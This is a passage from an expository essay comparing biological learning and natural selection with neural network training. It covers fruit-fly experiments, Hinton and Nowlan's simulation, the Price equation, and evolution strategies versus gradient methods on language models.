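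The speed test is harder to defend on this view, because there may be many levels and no natural point dividing slow mechanism from fast content. Behrouz and colleagues also argue that no clear border separates training a model from using it.

Momentum shows that speed can even give the wrong order. It is a common addition to gradient descent in which the optimiser keeps a running total of past gradients and uses it in each update. In the version that Behrouz and colleagues describe,

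mₙ₊₁ = mₙ + η∇L(θₙ)

θₙ₊₁ = θₙ − mₙ₊₁

where *m* is the momentum and the other symbols are as before. Take the loss (θ − 3)² again, with a start at 0 and a step size of 0.1. The first update is the same as without momentum, but the second moves θ to 1.68 instead of 1.08, because the first gradient still contributes.

Momentum affects how the learner responds to new data, so it belongs to the learning mechanism more clearly than the network's weights do. But Behrouz and colleagues put momentum at a faster level than the weights, because the program has to calculate it first. Classifying slow things as mechanisms and fast things as content would therefore make the weights the mechanism and momentum the content. Momentum is also partly content in the ordinary sense, since it summarizes past gradients, while the rule for updating it stays fixed.

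An even simpler problem with using speed on the digit network is that all its parameters update together. A parameter that helps detect edges in any picture therefore updates as often as one that encodes the shape of a particular 7.

Update speed is still useful evidence of which component shapes the other. A slow component stays roughly constant while a faster one learns, so it can set the conditions for that learning. For example, an initialisation that an outer loop improves between tasks sets the starting point for learning within each task. But a component can be slower without helping the faster one learn. Behrouz and colleagues also report experiments with Hope, a model that combines several update speeds. These experiments test whether such a design performs well, so they don't show that update frequency separates mechanism from content.

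### Why the functional test carries over to networks

The functional test doesn't depend on genes, bodies or generations, so it can work for networks as well as for animals. It helps to split it into two questions:

1. **Does the component affect how the system learns?** Give the system new tasks and measure how much data it needs to reach a given standard. Then change the component, leave everything else alone, and try the same tasks again. If the amount of data changes, the component is part of the learning mechanism for those tasks.
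2. **Does the component result from particular data?** Find out whether it would have been different if the system had learned from different data. If so, it is learned content.

The tasks have to be new because learned content also reduces the need for data about whatever it was learned from. A bird that already fears brown snakes doesn't need more encounters with them, but it may learn about hawks no faster than other birds.

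The answer to both questions can be yes. A step size fixed by an engineer affects learning but does not come from the training data. A fear of brown snakes comes from data and has little effect on learning about anything else. The ability to read comes from data and has a large effect on later learning. When selection favours something with both properties, we need further evidence to tell which property led to its selection. A bird's prior about snakes, for example, might have spread because it was already nearly right about the local snakes or because it helped birds learn about new ones.

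One weakness of the test is that its answer depends on the choice of tasks. In the one-parameter example, the distance still to go after *t* updates with a step size of 0.1 is

0.8ᵗ × |start − best value|

so a better start helps by reducing the initial distance. If the tasks have best values of 2, 3 and 4, a learner that starts at 3 is on average 0.67 away, while one that starts at 0 is 3 away. If the best values are 3 and −7, both learners are on average 5 away. A start at 3 therefore helps with learning across the first group of tasks, but across the second it is just the answer to one of them. Two researchers could use different groups of tasks and classify the same starting value differently without either making a mistake.

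For animals, the natural choice is the range of situations their ancestors faced, although biologists often know little about those situations. For networks, engineers choose the tasks, and a narrow set can make a memorised answer look like an ability to learn.

The other weakness is that the answer comes in degrees. Knowing about brown snakes might help a bird slightly with other snakes, and learning to read English helps a great deal with Spanish and hardly at all with Chinese. The test measures the size of these effects, but there is no fixed size at which content becomes a mechanism. A step size is also much easier to change on its own than a skill that depends on thousands of weights.

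## When natural selection favours learning over inherited answers

Natural selection can give a bird an inborn fear of snakes, or it can leave the bird to learn which animals are dangerous. An inborn response is ready at once, but it is wrong whenever the world differs from the one in which it evolved. A learner can adjust to such differences, but it makes mistakes while learning. Biologists and philosophers have worked out roughly when selection should favour each, and a few biologists have tested these predictions by breeding fruit flies.

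### How reliable a cue has to be

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple condition, based on work by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. Suppose a bird keeps meeting unfamiliar animals. Each is either harmless (state 1) or dangerous (state 2), and the bird can either keep feeding (response 1) or flee (response 2). W₁₂ is the bird's fitness when it makes response 1 in state 2, and so on for the other combinations. *P* is the share of animals that are harmless.

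A bird that always feeds has an average fitness of

P × W₁₁ + (1 − P) × W₁₂

Another bird follows a cue, such as the animal's size. It correctly feeds near a harmless animal with probability *a*, and correctly flees from a dangerous one with probability *b*. Its average fitness is

P × [a × W₁₁ + (1 − a) × W₂₁] + (1 − P) × [b × W₂₂ + (1 − b) × W₁₂]

Compared with the bird that always feeds, this bird loses P × (1 − a) × (W₁₁ − W₂₁) through needless flights and gains (1 − P) × b × (W₂₂ − W₁₂) through escapes. The cue is worth following if the gain is larger than the loss, which we can rearrange as

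b / (1 − a) > P × (W₁₁ − W₂₁) / [(1 − P) × (W₂₂ − W₁₂)]

Suppose both kinds of mistake are equally bad for the bird and 80 percent of animals are harmless. The right-hand side is then 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. If the cue is right 75 percent of the time in both states, the left-hand side is 0.75 / 0.25, or 3, and the bird should ignore it. If the cue is right 85 percent of the time, the left-hand side is about 5.7 and the bird should follow it. Always feeding is the right response 80 percent of the time, so a cue has to be right more often than that to be worth following.

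The result changes if one mistake is worse than the other. If failing to flee does five times as much harm as fleeing needlessly, the right-hand side falls to 0.8, and even tossing a coin is better than always feeding. If a needless flight does 1 unit of harm, the average harm per encounter is 1 for always feeding, 0.9 for a coin toss, 0.8 for always fleeing and 0.45 for following the cue that is right 75 percent of the time. Following a cue has to do less harm than the best fixed response, which is now always fleeing. The cue that fell short in the first example easily meets that condition here.

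An inborn reflex can follow a cue without any learning. For a learner, the cue is its own past experience, so *a* and *b* depend on how well the past predicts the future and how quickly the animal learns. This suggests that learning should do well when the best response differs between generations but stays the same long enough within one lifetime to be learned.

The condition also assumes that detecting the state of the world does not reduce fitness. In the first example, the better cue was right only five percentage points more often than the fixed response, so a fairly small reduction in fitness could cancel its advantage.

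### Breeding fruit flies for learning

Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, created conditions in which an inborn preference would be little use in the long run. They took descendants of about 2,000 flies from Basel and set up eight experimental and eight control populations. Mery (2003), in *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, a doctoral thesis that includes the study, describes the procedure for each generation:

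1. The researchers put 150 adult flies from each population in a dark cage with two dishes of jelly on which to lay eggs, one made with orange juice and one with pineapple juice.
2. For the first three hours, one of the dishes in the experimental cages also contained quinine, a bitter substance that flies avoid.
3. The researchers then supplied fresh dishes without quinine, and did so again three hours later.
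4. They bred the next generation from 250 eggs that the flies laid in the last three hours, using only eggs on the fruit that had not contained quinine.

The quinine was in the pineapple in odd-numbered generations and in the orange in even-numbered ones. An inborn preference for orange was therefore right only half the time. A fly could do better by remembering which fruit had tasted bitter several hours earlier. The control populations went through the same procedure without quinine.

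At first, the quinine had no detectable effect on where the flies later laid their eggs. From about generation 15, the experimental flies clearly avoided the fruit that had contained it. Without training, they still had the same preference as the control flies, so selection had not given them a taste for either fruit. Mery estimates that by generation 23, learning gave them a 15 percent fitness advantage over the controls under these conditions.

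Later tests showed that the experimental flies learned faster. A single 45-minute session with quinine changed where they laid their eggs, whereas the control flies needed a total of 135 or 225 minutes, depending on the fruit. After 315 minutes of training, both groups did equally well. The experimental flies also remembered for longer. After 225 minutes of training, they still avoided the fruit three hours later, but the control flies showed no detectable effect after two hours.

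The experimental flies could also learn to avoid apple or tomato, which the researchers had not used during selection. The functional test requires this kind of evidence, because an inherited answer about oranges would not help a fly learn about tomatoes. Selection therefore seems to have improved the learning mechanism. However, the new task was very similar to the old one, since both involved quinine, fruit and egg-laying. Mery mentions an unpublished result in which the flies also learned better with sugar as a reward, which would suggest a broader improvement.

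This improvement had a drawback. Mery and Kawecki (2003), in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, compared larvae from five of the populations bred for learning with larvae from five control populations. They put ten eggs from one population in a vial with ten eggs from a standard white-eyed strain, and counted how many of each survived to adulthood. With plenty of yeast, the two sets of populations did equally well. When food was scarce, the larvae from the populations bred for learning did worse. Crosses between populations gave the same result, which makes inbreeding an unlikely explanation.

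A fly has this disadvantage whether or not it ever learns anything. Using the ability seems to be harmful too, because Mery found that flies that had to learn something every day laid fewer eggs. In *Learning ability and longevity*, Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008) found a trade-off between learning and lifespan, with flies from long-lived populations showing almost 40 percent less learning ability early in life. These disadvantages may help explain why wild flies learn less well than selection could make them.

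### Prepared learning

Selection can also affect which associations an animal learns easily. In the classic example of prepared learning, described in the review *Origins of Knowledge*, rats readily associate a taste with sickness and a sight or sound with an electric shock, but have more trouble with the reverse pairings. The usual explanation is that food often made the rats' ancestors ill, while sights and sounds were better warnings of injury.

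Explanations like this are easy to invent after the fact. The biologist Aimee Dunlap, quoted by her university (UMSL, 2014), called earlier accounts of prepared learning "nothing more than Monday morning quarterbacking". In *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, Dunlap and Stephens (2014) tested the idea by controlling what the ancestors experienced. They bred fruit flies for 40 generations in environments where quinine was paired with a colour or an odour, and varied how reliable each pairing was. According to a blog post, *“Prepared learning” in bats* (2016), they used four kinds of environment, with ten populations in each.

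The flies' learning changed in the direction Dunlap and Stephens had predicted. Where odour was a reliable guide and colour was not, the flies became better at learning from quinine paired with an odour and worse when it was paired with a colour. The reliability of a cue therefore affected both whether learning was worthwhile and what the flies could learn well.

The experiment does not show exactly what evolved. The rats' preferences depended on the consequence, since taste was a good signal for sickness but not for shock. Dunlap and Stephens used only quinine as a consequence, so their flies might have become readier to associate odours with bitterness in particular, or simply more responsive to odours.

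In either case, the result is somewhere between a general ability to learn and an inherited answer. The flies inherited a mechanism that worked better for odours than for colours, because odours had been more informative in their ancestors' environment, but they did not inherit the knowledge that a particular odour was bad. The mechanism therefore contains some information about the world, much like the priors of a Bayesian learner.

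### Hinton and Nowlan's simulation

Learning can help natural selection find an inherited answer even in a world that never changes, where the cue condition seems to suggest that learning has little value. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, imagined an organism whose brain has 20 possible connections and is useful only if all 20 are set correctly. An organism with 19 correct connections does no better than one with none. Only one of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations works, so selection cannot favour any organism over another until one happens to have it.

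In the simulation, each connection has its own gene, which comes in three versions. One sets the connection correctly and another sets it incorrectly. The third, written "?", leaves a switch that the organism can set by learning. The simulation works as follows:

1. The program creates 1,000 organisms. Each gene has a 25 percent chance of being right, a 25 percent chance of being wrong and a 50 percent chance of being learnable.
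2. Each organism gets 1,000 guesses. For each guess, it sets all its switches at random. If all 20 connections are ever correct, it stops guessing and keeps those settings.
3. The program chooses parents for the next generation. An organism's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to 1 + 19n/1000, where *n* is the number of guesses it had left when it succeeded.
4. Each child gets a mixture of its parents' genes, but not their switch settings, so it has to start guessing again.

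An organism with even one wrong gene can never succeed and always scores 1. The formula gives the following averages for organisms with no wrong genes:

| Genes left to learning | Chance that one guess is right | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1.0 |
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 19.4 |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 19.9 |
| 0 | Certain | 20 |

Without learning, an organism would score 20 if all its genes were right and 1 otherwise. Learning turns this single spike into a slope, so selection can favour organisms that have only part of the answer in their genes.

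Only about three of the first 1,000 organisms would have no wrong genes, but that can be enough. In *Cooperation as well as learning*, a commentary on the simulation, Houghton (2024) reports that the wrong genes had disappeared by about generation 20, when about 55 percent of the genes were right and 45 percent were still learnable. This took around 20,000 organisms, far fewer than the million or so possible combinations. The organisms may have made millions of guesses, but a guess takes far fewer resources than producing a new organism.

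Hinton and Nowlan never found a solution when they ran the simulation without learning. Even if an organism had been born with the right combination, mating would probably have broken it up, because its partner would have had different genes.

This is an example of the Baldwin effect, in which learning within a lifetime changes which inherited traits selection favours, although offspring inherit nothing that their parents learned. Passing on the learned switch settings would have been Lamarckian inheritance. Hinton and Nowlan point out that this would be difficult even if there were a route from the brain to the genes. The organism would have to work out which genetic changes would produce the brain it had after learning, and the process by which genes produce brains is extremely complicated.

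### From learned answers to inherited ones

When right genes replace learnable ones, descendants are born with an answer that their ancestors had to learn. The biologist Conrad Waddington called this genetic assimilation. Organisms that happen to have more right genes need fewer guesses and have more offspring, so no information has to pass from an animal's brain to its genes. Genetic assimilation requires the right answer to stay the same for many generations, because otherwise a gene that fixed the answer would soon become wrong.

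Assimilation can also be incomplete. An organism with two switches scores 19.9 on average, so it has almost nothing to gain from fixing them genetically. Hinton and Nowlan give this as the reason for the weak selection on the last few genes. But it doesn't fully explain why 45 percent of genes, about nine of the 20, remained learnable. An organism with nine switches scores only about 12, so it would still gain a lot from having fewer. Part of the explanation may be that the successful population descended from just a few organisms and lost the right versions of some genes early on by chance.

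In this simulation, selection changes how many connections the genes set correctly and how many they leave to learning. It does not improve the learning rule, because every organism learns the same way, by guessing at random and recognising the right answer if it finds it. Learning helps selection to find inherited answers here, whereas in Mery and Kawecki's flies selection favoured better learning.

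The simulation is also an extreme case. Hinton and Nowlan say that the Baldwin effect matters only where evolution would otherwise struggle to find a solution. If having half the right connections were somewhat useful, selection could make progress without learning.

Cooperation can also reward partial answers. Houghton replaced learning with cooperation, so that a group of four organisms succeeded if, for each of the 20 genes, at least one member had the right version. The average number of right genes rose quickly to 16. But neither is likely to help with every trait. Houghton notes that an animal can't use learning to make up for having only 5 percent of an eye.

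### Learning when the right answer stays the same

Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, tested how learning and inborn preferences affect each other in real animals. They used the same cages and fruits as before, but each population had the same right answer in every generation. They compared four kinds of population, with eight of each at the start:

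| | No quinine | Quinine in the wrong fruit for the first three hours |
|---|---|---|
| **Orange always right** | Innate Orange | Learning Orange |
| **Pineapple always right** | Innate Pineapple | Learning Pineapple |

In an experiment that lasted 47 generations, some flies could learn which fruit to avoid, while others had to rely on their inborn preference.

Learning ability improved in both kinds of population that had quinine, although this was not clear in the Learning Orange flies until generation 46. The flies' inborn preferences were still far from perfect, even though a strong enough inborn preference would have been right every time. A model by the biologist Daniel Papaj had predicted that learning would be useful for as long as inborn preferences were imperfect. Learning might lose its advantage once the inborn response was good enough.

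The effect of the opportunity to learn on inborn preferences depended on the fruit. The original flies laid about 42 percent of their eggs on pineapple. By generation 46, untrained flies from the Learning Pineapple populations laid 45 to 52 percent of their eggs there, compared with 41 to 43 percent for Innate Pineapple. The opportunity to learn had apparently helped an inborn preference for pineapple evolve. With orange, however, the Innate Orange flies evolved a stronger inborn preference than the Learning Orange flies.

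According to Mery, learning can either increase or reduce the differences in reproductive success on which selection acts. Hinton and Nowlan's simulation shows both effects. Without learning, organisms with 10 and 15 learnable genes would have the same score. With learning, they score 7.9 and 1.3 respectively, so selection can favour those with 10. But learning also gives organisms with two learnable genes almost the same score as those with none, which almost removes the advantage of having the complete answer in the genes.

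In *Evolutionary ecology of learning*, Kawecki describes the fly experiment as the first direct evidence that learning can both speed up and slow down genetic evolution. The evidence from the later generations is fairly thin, however, because an insecticide accident at generation 27 wiped out 14 of the 39 remaining populations, leaving only four each of Learning Pineapple and Innate Pineapple. Mery and Kawecki also couldn't explain why the Learning Pineapple flies, which had evolved in conditions that rewarded learning to avoid orange, responded much more strongly when trained to avoid pineapple.

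### The genomic bottleneck

Even if the right answer never changes, the genome may be too small to encode it. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this limit the genomic bottleneck in a 2019 paper, *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*.

The human genome is far too small to list every connection in the brain. It has about 3 billion letters, each of which can be one of four, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits. The brain has around 86 billion neurons and perhaps 100 trillion connections. It takes about 36 bits to pick out one neuron from 86 billion, so a complete list of where each connection goes would need about 3.6 million billion bits, roughly 600,000 times what the whole genome can hold.

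The limit doesn't apply to every animal. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Listing the connections would take only about 60,000 bits, and the worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits.

The genome of an animal with a large brain has to contain rules for growing connections instead of a list of them. For example, a single rule that connects each cell of a certain type to its neighbours could produce millions of connections. The 1990 paper *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* makes the similar point that genes specify the coarse features of a nervous system, and experience refines them using more information than the genes could hold.

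Large-brained animals may still inherit more than learning mechanisms, because a short set of rules can produce a useful inborn behaviour. Shuvaev and colleagues tested this with artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). Their "genome" was a small network that took labels for two neurons in a larger network and produced the weight of the connection between them. Repeating this for every pair generated all the larger network's weights.

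The small network could be several orders of magnitude smaller than the set of weights it generated, yet the larger network could perform almost as well before any training of its own as a fully trained one. The compressed code also helped networks adapt to new tasks on complex problems, but not on simple ones. The same code could therefore supply both a good starting answer and a better starting point for learning. Because these were artificial networks, the result shows that such encoding is possible, but not how much of an animal's behaviour its genome encodes this way.

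Natural selection therefore favours inherited answers most strongly when the same response is nearly always right, learning has large drawbacks or is unreliable, and the genome can encode the answer compactly. Better learning does best when the right response varies but experience predicts it well enough for the benefits of learning to outweigh its drawbacks. It can also spread when the right response is constant but the inherited one is still poor.

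## Whether gradient descent is a form of selection

Natural selection improved learning in Mery and Kawecki's flies because only some flies contributed to the next generation. Gradient descent improves a neural network without births or deaths. But under certain conditions, the average of an evolving population changes by the same formula as the parameters of a network in training. If that makes gradient descent a form of selection, some of what biologists know about selection for learning may apply to training.

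### Three equations for an evolving population

Suppose a population contains three types of bird in equal shares, with trait values of 0, 1 and 2 and fitnesses of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The replicator equation, which applied earlier to both genes and beliefs, multiplies each type's share by w / w̄, its fitness divided by the average fitness. The average fitness is 1.1, so the shares change from a third each to about 30.3, 33.3 and 36.4 percent. The average trait value rises from 1 to about 1.061.

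The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, gives the change in the average directly:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here *z* is the trait value, z̄ is its average and Δ means the change from one generation to the next. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait, which is the average of w × z minus the product of the two averages. E means an average over the population, so E(w × Δz) accounts for any difference between parents and their offspring. In the example, the covariance is 1.167 − 1.1, or 0.067, and dividing by the average fitness gives 0.061. The other term is zero if offspring have exactly their parents' values. If every offspring's value were 0.1 lower than its parent's, that term would be −0.1, and the average would fall by 0.039 despite selection.

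A covariance is also a variance multiplied by a slope. The variance of the trait is 0.667, and fitness rises by 0.1 for each unit of the trait, which again gives 0.067. Russell Lande used this relationship in the 1970s to write the change as a gradient:

Δz̄ = G ∇ln W̄

*G* is the heritable variance of the trait, W̄ is the average fitness, and ∇ln W̄ is how steeply the natural logarithm of average fitness rises with the average trait. With several traits, *G* is a matrix of variances and covariances. The gradient in the example is 0.1 / 1.1, or 0.091, and multiplying it by 0.667 gives 0.061 again. Lande's equation assumes that the trait follows a bell curve, but it is exact here because fitness rises linearly with the trait.

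A gradient method that climbs log-fitness from 1 with a step size of 0.667 also moves to 1.061. The population's variance therefore acts as a step size, but the two processes later diverge. Without mutation, every member of the population eventually has a trait value of 2. The variance is then zero, so the population stops changing, while the gradient method continues to 3 and beyond.

### Frank's force-metric-bias law

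The evolutionary biologist Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, argues that nearly all learning algorithms have the same structure as natural selection. The law is

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

where θ is the list of parameters or average traits. The force *f* pushes towards better performance, and the metric *M* is a matrix that rescales the push in different directions. The bias *b* covers changes that don't come directly from the force, such as momentum, and ξ is random noise with an average of zero.

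Frank gets there from the Price equation as follows:

1. Rewrite the covariance of fitness and traits as the traits' covariance matrix multiplied by the slopes of fitness. These become *M* and *f*.
2. Put changes in the traits themselves, as opposed to changes in how common each type is, into *b*.
3. Add the noise.
4. Let the population become more and more concentrated around its average. The slopes then become ordinary gradients, and the law describes a single set of parameters.

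At the last step, the population's variances shrink towards zero, so the metric has to come from somewhere else. In each learning algorithm, it comes from the choices of the person who designed it:

| Process | Metric | Force | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Covariance of traits in the population | Slope of fitness | Differences between parents and offspring |
| Plain gradient descent | The same step size for every parameter | Gradient | None |
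| Newton's method | Smaller steps where the gradient changes quickly | Gradient | None |
| Adam, a popular optimiser | A separate scale for each parameter, from past gradients | Gradient | Momentum |

The law is useful for comparing algorithms, but it isn't evidence that they work like evolution. Frank presents it as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis, and calls it "simply a notational partition of change". Because the formula has a term for each kind of change, almost any algorithm will fit it.

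Grimmer (2026) makes a related criticism in *Direct From Darwin*, calling the law "taxonomic rather than generative". The law can be used to sort an optimiser's parts into categories, but not to identify a fitness function, a mode of reproduction or a pattern of deaths that would produce that optimiser. It also doesn't explain the noise, although biologists have a definite theory of random changes in populations.

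### Grimmer's derivation

Grimmer starts with a model of evolution and asks which optimisers come out of it. The model has five main assumptions:

- Organisms reproduce asexually, so offspring inherit the entire genotype apart from mutations.
- The genotype is a list of continuous numbers, like a network's parameters.
- An organism's fitness doesn't depend on how common its type is.
- Mutation is blind. It adds random numbers from a bell curve with the same spread in every direction.
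- The group whose evolution one follows has a bell-curve distribution, and it is narrow enough that log-fitness curves only slightly across it.

In the simplest version, the group's average genotype φ and its variance σ² then change like this:

φ′ = φ + σ² ∇log F(φ) + ξ

σ′² = σ² + μ² − r²

*F* is fitness, μ² is the variance that mutation adds each generation, and r² is the variance of the noise ξ. Apart from the noise, the first line is gradient ascent with σ² as the step size.

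The noise arises because mutation keeps widening the group, which eventually breaks the assumption that it is narrow. One can deal with this by following a smaller group chosen at random from within it. The averages of these smaller groups differ, so choosing one shifts φ at random. This is a form of genetic drift, the biologists' term for change by chance. The narrower the chosen group, the larger the typical shift, and the noise must have exactly the variance that the choice removed:

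r² = μ² − (σ′² − σ²)

Suppose the step size is 0.10 and mutation adds 0.01 of variance per generation. Keeping the step size constant requires noise with a variance of 0.01, and cutting it to 0.08 requires noise with a variance of 0.03. The step size can't rise above 0.11 in one generation, because mutation adds only 0.01. Engineers often reduce the step size during training, but they don't normally add noise according to this rule, and the randomness from using small batches of examples doesn't replace that noise. Grimmer accounts for the randomness in stochastic gradient methods separately, by letting the environment change between generations.

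The relation allows gradient descent without noise if the mutation rate is zero and the step size is constant, but the match is then only approximate. For the loss (θ − 3)², with log-fitness −(θ − 3)² and a population with mean 0 and variance 0.1, one gradient step moves from 0 to 0.6, while one generation of selection moves the population mean to 0.5. After ten steps, gradient descent has reached 2.68 and the population mean 2.0, because selection keeps reducing the population's variance. With a starting variance of 0.01, the first step is 0.060 for gradient descent and 0.059 for the population mean, so the match depends heavily on the assumption that the population has a small variance.

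Adding noise is not enough to make Adam a form of selection. Its momentum can keep the parameters moving when the current gradient is zero, whereas a population with no differences in fitness can change only by drift. Momentum is compatible with Frank's law, which includes it in the bias term. Grimmer alters Adam so that past movement only widens the population in that direction, which strengthens selection there if there is currently a gradient. The altered version also scales its steps using only past gradients, because one has to choose the population's shape before knowing the slope at its new position. With these changes and the right noise, it still solved a standard test problem with a narrow, curving ridge.

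The derivation largely answers Grimmer's own complaint about Frank, because it gives a biological reason for each term and rules out some algorithms. It shows that certain noisy gradient algorithms can accurately simulate an evolving population, but not that a population is evolving inside the computer whenever someone trains a network.

### What ordinary training lacks

The digit network has only one set of parameters at a time. In Grimmer's rule, those parameters correspond to the average of a group whose other members exist only in the mathematics. This matters where the loss is flat. Grimmer describes a maze whose corridors all have the same fitness and whose walls are deadly. A large population gradually spreads along the corridors by mutation until some of its members find the way out. Plain gradient descent would stay where it started, because the gradient there is zero.

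Gradient descent also seems to lack the blind variation that Campbell thought selection required, because the program calculates a direction of improvement before it changes anything. This is a problem if an update is compared to a single mutation. In Grimmer's derivation, though, an update corresponds to a whole generation, in which blind mutation supplies variants and selection moves their average toward higher fitness, so the combined result need not be blind. The difference is that a training program uses calculus to find the result without producing the variants.

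Gradient descent involves inheritance but no differential reproduction. Each set of parameters has exactly one successor, which inherits its values with small changes, so no type of network leaves more descendants than another.

Finally, gradient descent assigns credit much more precisely. A bird's survival is one outcome for its whole genome, so in an asexual population a slightly harmful gene can spread because it shares a genome with a very useful one. Gradient descent calculates a separate effect on the loss for each of the digit network's 23,860 parameters. A population of 30 provides only 30 scores, but an unlimited population that varied in every direction would contain the same information as the gradient, which is why the formulas can agree.

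In *Induction, Popper, and machine learning*, Nielson and Elton (2021) count any process that generates possible solutions and keeps the better ones over time as selection. The variants don't have to be random or inherit anything. One of their examples, from Campbell, is a single-celled paramecium that meets an obstacle and tries different directions until one is clear. They also count gradient descent, since it uses the slope of the loss to try a better set of weights and stops when the loss no longer improves.

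This fits gradient descent less neatly than it fits the paramecium. Plain gradient descent never compares its new parameters with the old ones and rejects the worse set. Starting from 0 with a step size of 1 on the loss (θ − 3)², it alternates between 0 and 6 forever. Something has to check the loss to determine when to stop or which parameters to keep, usually a separate part of the training program.

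| Definition of selection | What it requires | Does plain gradient descent meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Frank's law | A change that fits the formula | Yes, but so does almost any learning algorithm |
| Nielson and Elton | Generating solutions by any method and keeping the better ones over time | Yes, if the rule for stopping counts as part of it |
| Grimmer's model | A narrow asexual group and the right amount of noise | Only approximately, with a constant step size and no mutation |
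| Campbell | Blind variation and selective retention | No, because it calculates the direction first |
| The focused sense | Some variants doing better than others because of how they differ | No, because only one network exists |
| Lewontin | Variation, inheritance and differential reproduction | No, because it has only inheritance |

Gradient descent therefore meets the broad definitions of selection but not the ones biologists would normally use. As in natural selection, though, changes persist because of their effect on a measure of success, so we can still ask whether a change persisted because it made a network learn better or because it supplied an answer.

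### What the selected unit would be

If gradient descent does select, it isn't obvious what it selects. The most literal candidate is a single weight, because each has its own entry in the gradient. But a weight's effect on the network depends on other weights. If one weight multiplies a signal by *a* and the next multiplies the result by *b*, then when *a* is zero, changing *b* has no effect and the gradient for *b* is zero. A weight also has no rival versions to compete with.

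A circuit, meaning a group of weights that together perform a step such as detecting an edge, is a better candidate. A network starts with many random weights, so it contains many rudimentary circuits, some more useful than others. According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Nielson and Elton cite, much of training consists of finding the best small network among these random starting weights.

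Competition between circuits can follow the replicator equation. Suppose a network has two paths to its output, each with two weights of 0.1 in series. One path receives an input of 2 and the other an input of 1. The output is the sum of the two paths, 0.03, and the correct output is 1. With squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1, one update multiplies each weight in the first path by 1.388 and each weight in the second by 1.194. The first path's share of the total weight rises from 50 to 53.8 percent, as would the share of a type of organism with fitness 1.388 in a population split evenly between it and a type with fitness 1.194.

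The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight in its path, so a path grows at a rate proportional to its size, as a population does. But the circuits expand instead of reproducing. The less useful path also grows, but more slowly, and both stop growing once the error reaches zero. In a large network, many circuits share weights, so it may not be clear where one ends and another begins.

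The loss measures how well the whole network performs, which makes the network the interactor in Hull's terms. But it has no competitors unless engineers train several networks.

Engineers often train a model several times to choose settings such as the step size. Nielson and Elton describe this as two nested processes, with gradient descent adjusting the weights inside a search over settings. The search is selection in the focused sense, with the run as its unit, because the engineers compare actual training runs and keep the one that does best. A run might do best because its step size helps it learn or because its random starting weights happened to suit the task, and the final loss isn't enough to tell which.

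### Evolution strategies on language models

Engineers can also train a network with a real population. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, did this with language models that had up to 8 billion parameters. Their method, a type of evolution strategy, repeats four steps:

1. Make 30 versions of the model by adding a little random noise to every parameter.
2. Let each version answer the training questions, and give it one score.
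3. Rescale the scores so that their average is zero.
4. Multiply each version's noise by its score, average the results, and add a small multiple of that average to the original parameters.

The original network therefore moves towards the versions that did well and away from those that did badly. The method has a population, blind variation and a single score for each whole network, and it never calculates a gradient. It still isn't much like a breeding population, because the program discards every version and updates only the original network's parameters.

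Qiu and colleagues compared this evolution strategy with two standard reinforcement learning methods that use gradients, PPO and GRPO. GRPO generates several answers to the same question and makes the better-scoring answers more likely. It varies the answers, whereas an evolution strategy varies the weights. In the main task, Countdown, the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it could make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

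Across seven models, the evolution strategy raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and about 21 for GRPO. The smallest model went from 0.1 to 14.4 percent with the evolution strategy but never got above 0.5 percent with the other methods. In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues rewarded models for short answers. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, unless they were also penalised enough for moving away from the original model. Models trained with the evolution strategy didn't do this, even without a penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the evolution strategy searches for regions of parameters where many nearby models score well, and that a trick that works only for one exact set of weights would do badly there. They say their broader explanation of why the methods behave differently still needs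 direct evidence.

The difference in accuracy may not reflect the methods themselves. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, compared evolution strategies with GRPO on four tasks and two small models, and GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons. Most of the differences were about four points or less, though on Countdown one model reached 37.6 percent with GRPO and 15.2 percent with the evolution strategy. The other model's best Countdown accuracy with GRPO was 14.8 percent in the earlier study by Qiu and colleagues, but 56.4 percent for Abdi and colleagues. A gap that large suggests that the results depend heavily on how each team set up GRPO or measured accuracy.

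Abdi and colleagues also found that while a model learned Countdown with the evolution strategy, its accuracy on an unrelated language test fell by about 10 percent from its best level. Most of the improvement on Countdown had come by about the 200th update, but accuracy on the language test kept falling after that. GRPO did not cause this decline. The evolution strategy also changed the weights around 1,000 times as much as GRPO did.

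Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, explain most of that movement as drift. A language model has billions of parameters, and many combinations of changes to them have no effect on the score. The gradient is zero in those directions, so an idealised gradient method wouldn't move in them. An evolution strategy does move, because it estimates the right direction from only 30 random samples. If nothing affected the score at all, the expected squared distance from the start would be

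α² × T × d / N

where α is the step size, *T* is the number of updates, *d* is the number of parameters and *N* is the number of versions. Their main experiment used α = 0.00075, T = 100, N = 30 and a model with about 4 billion parameters. The formula then gives a distance of about 87. The measured distance after training on Countdown was also about 87, compared with 1 for GRPO. By this account, nearly all of the movement had nothing to do with the task.

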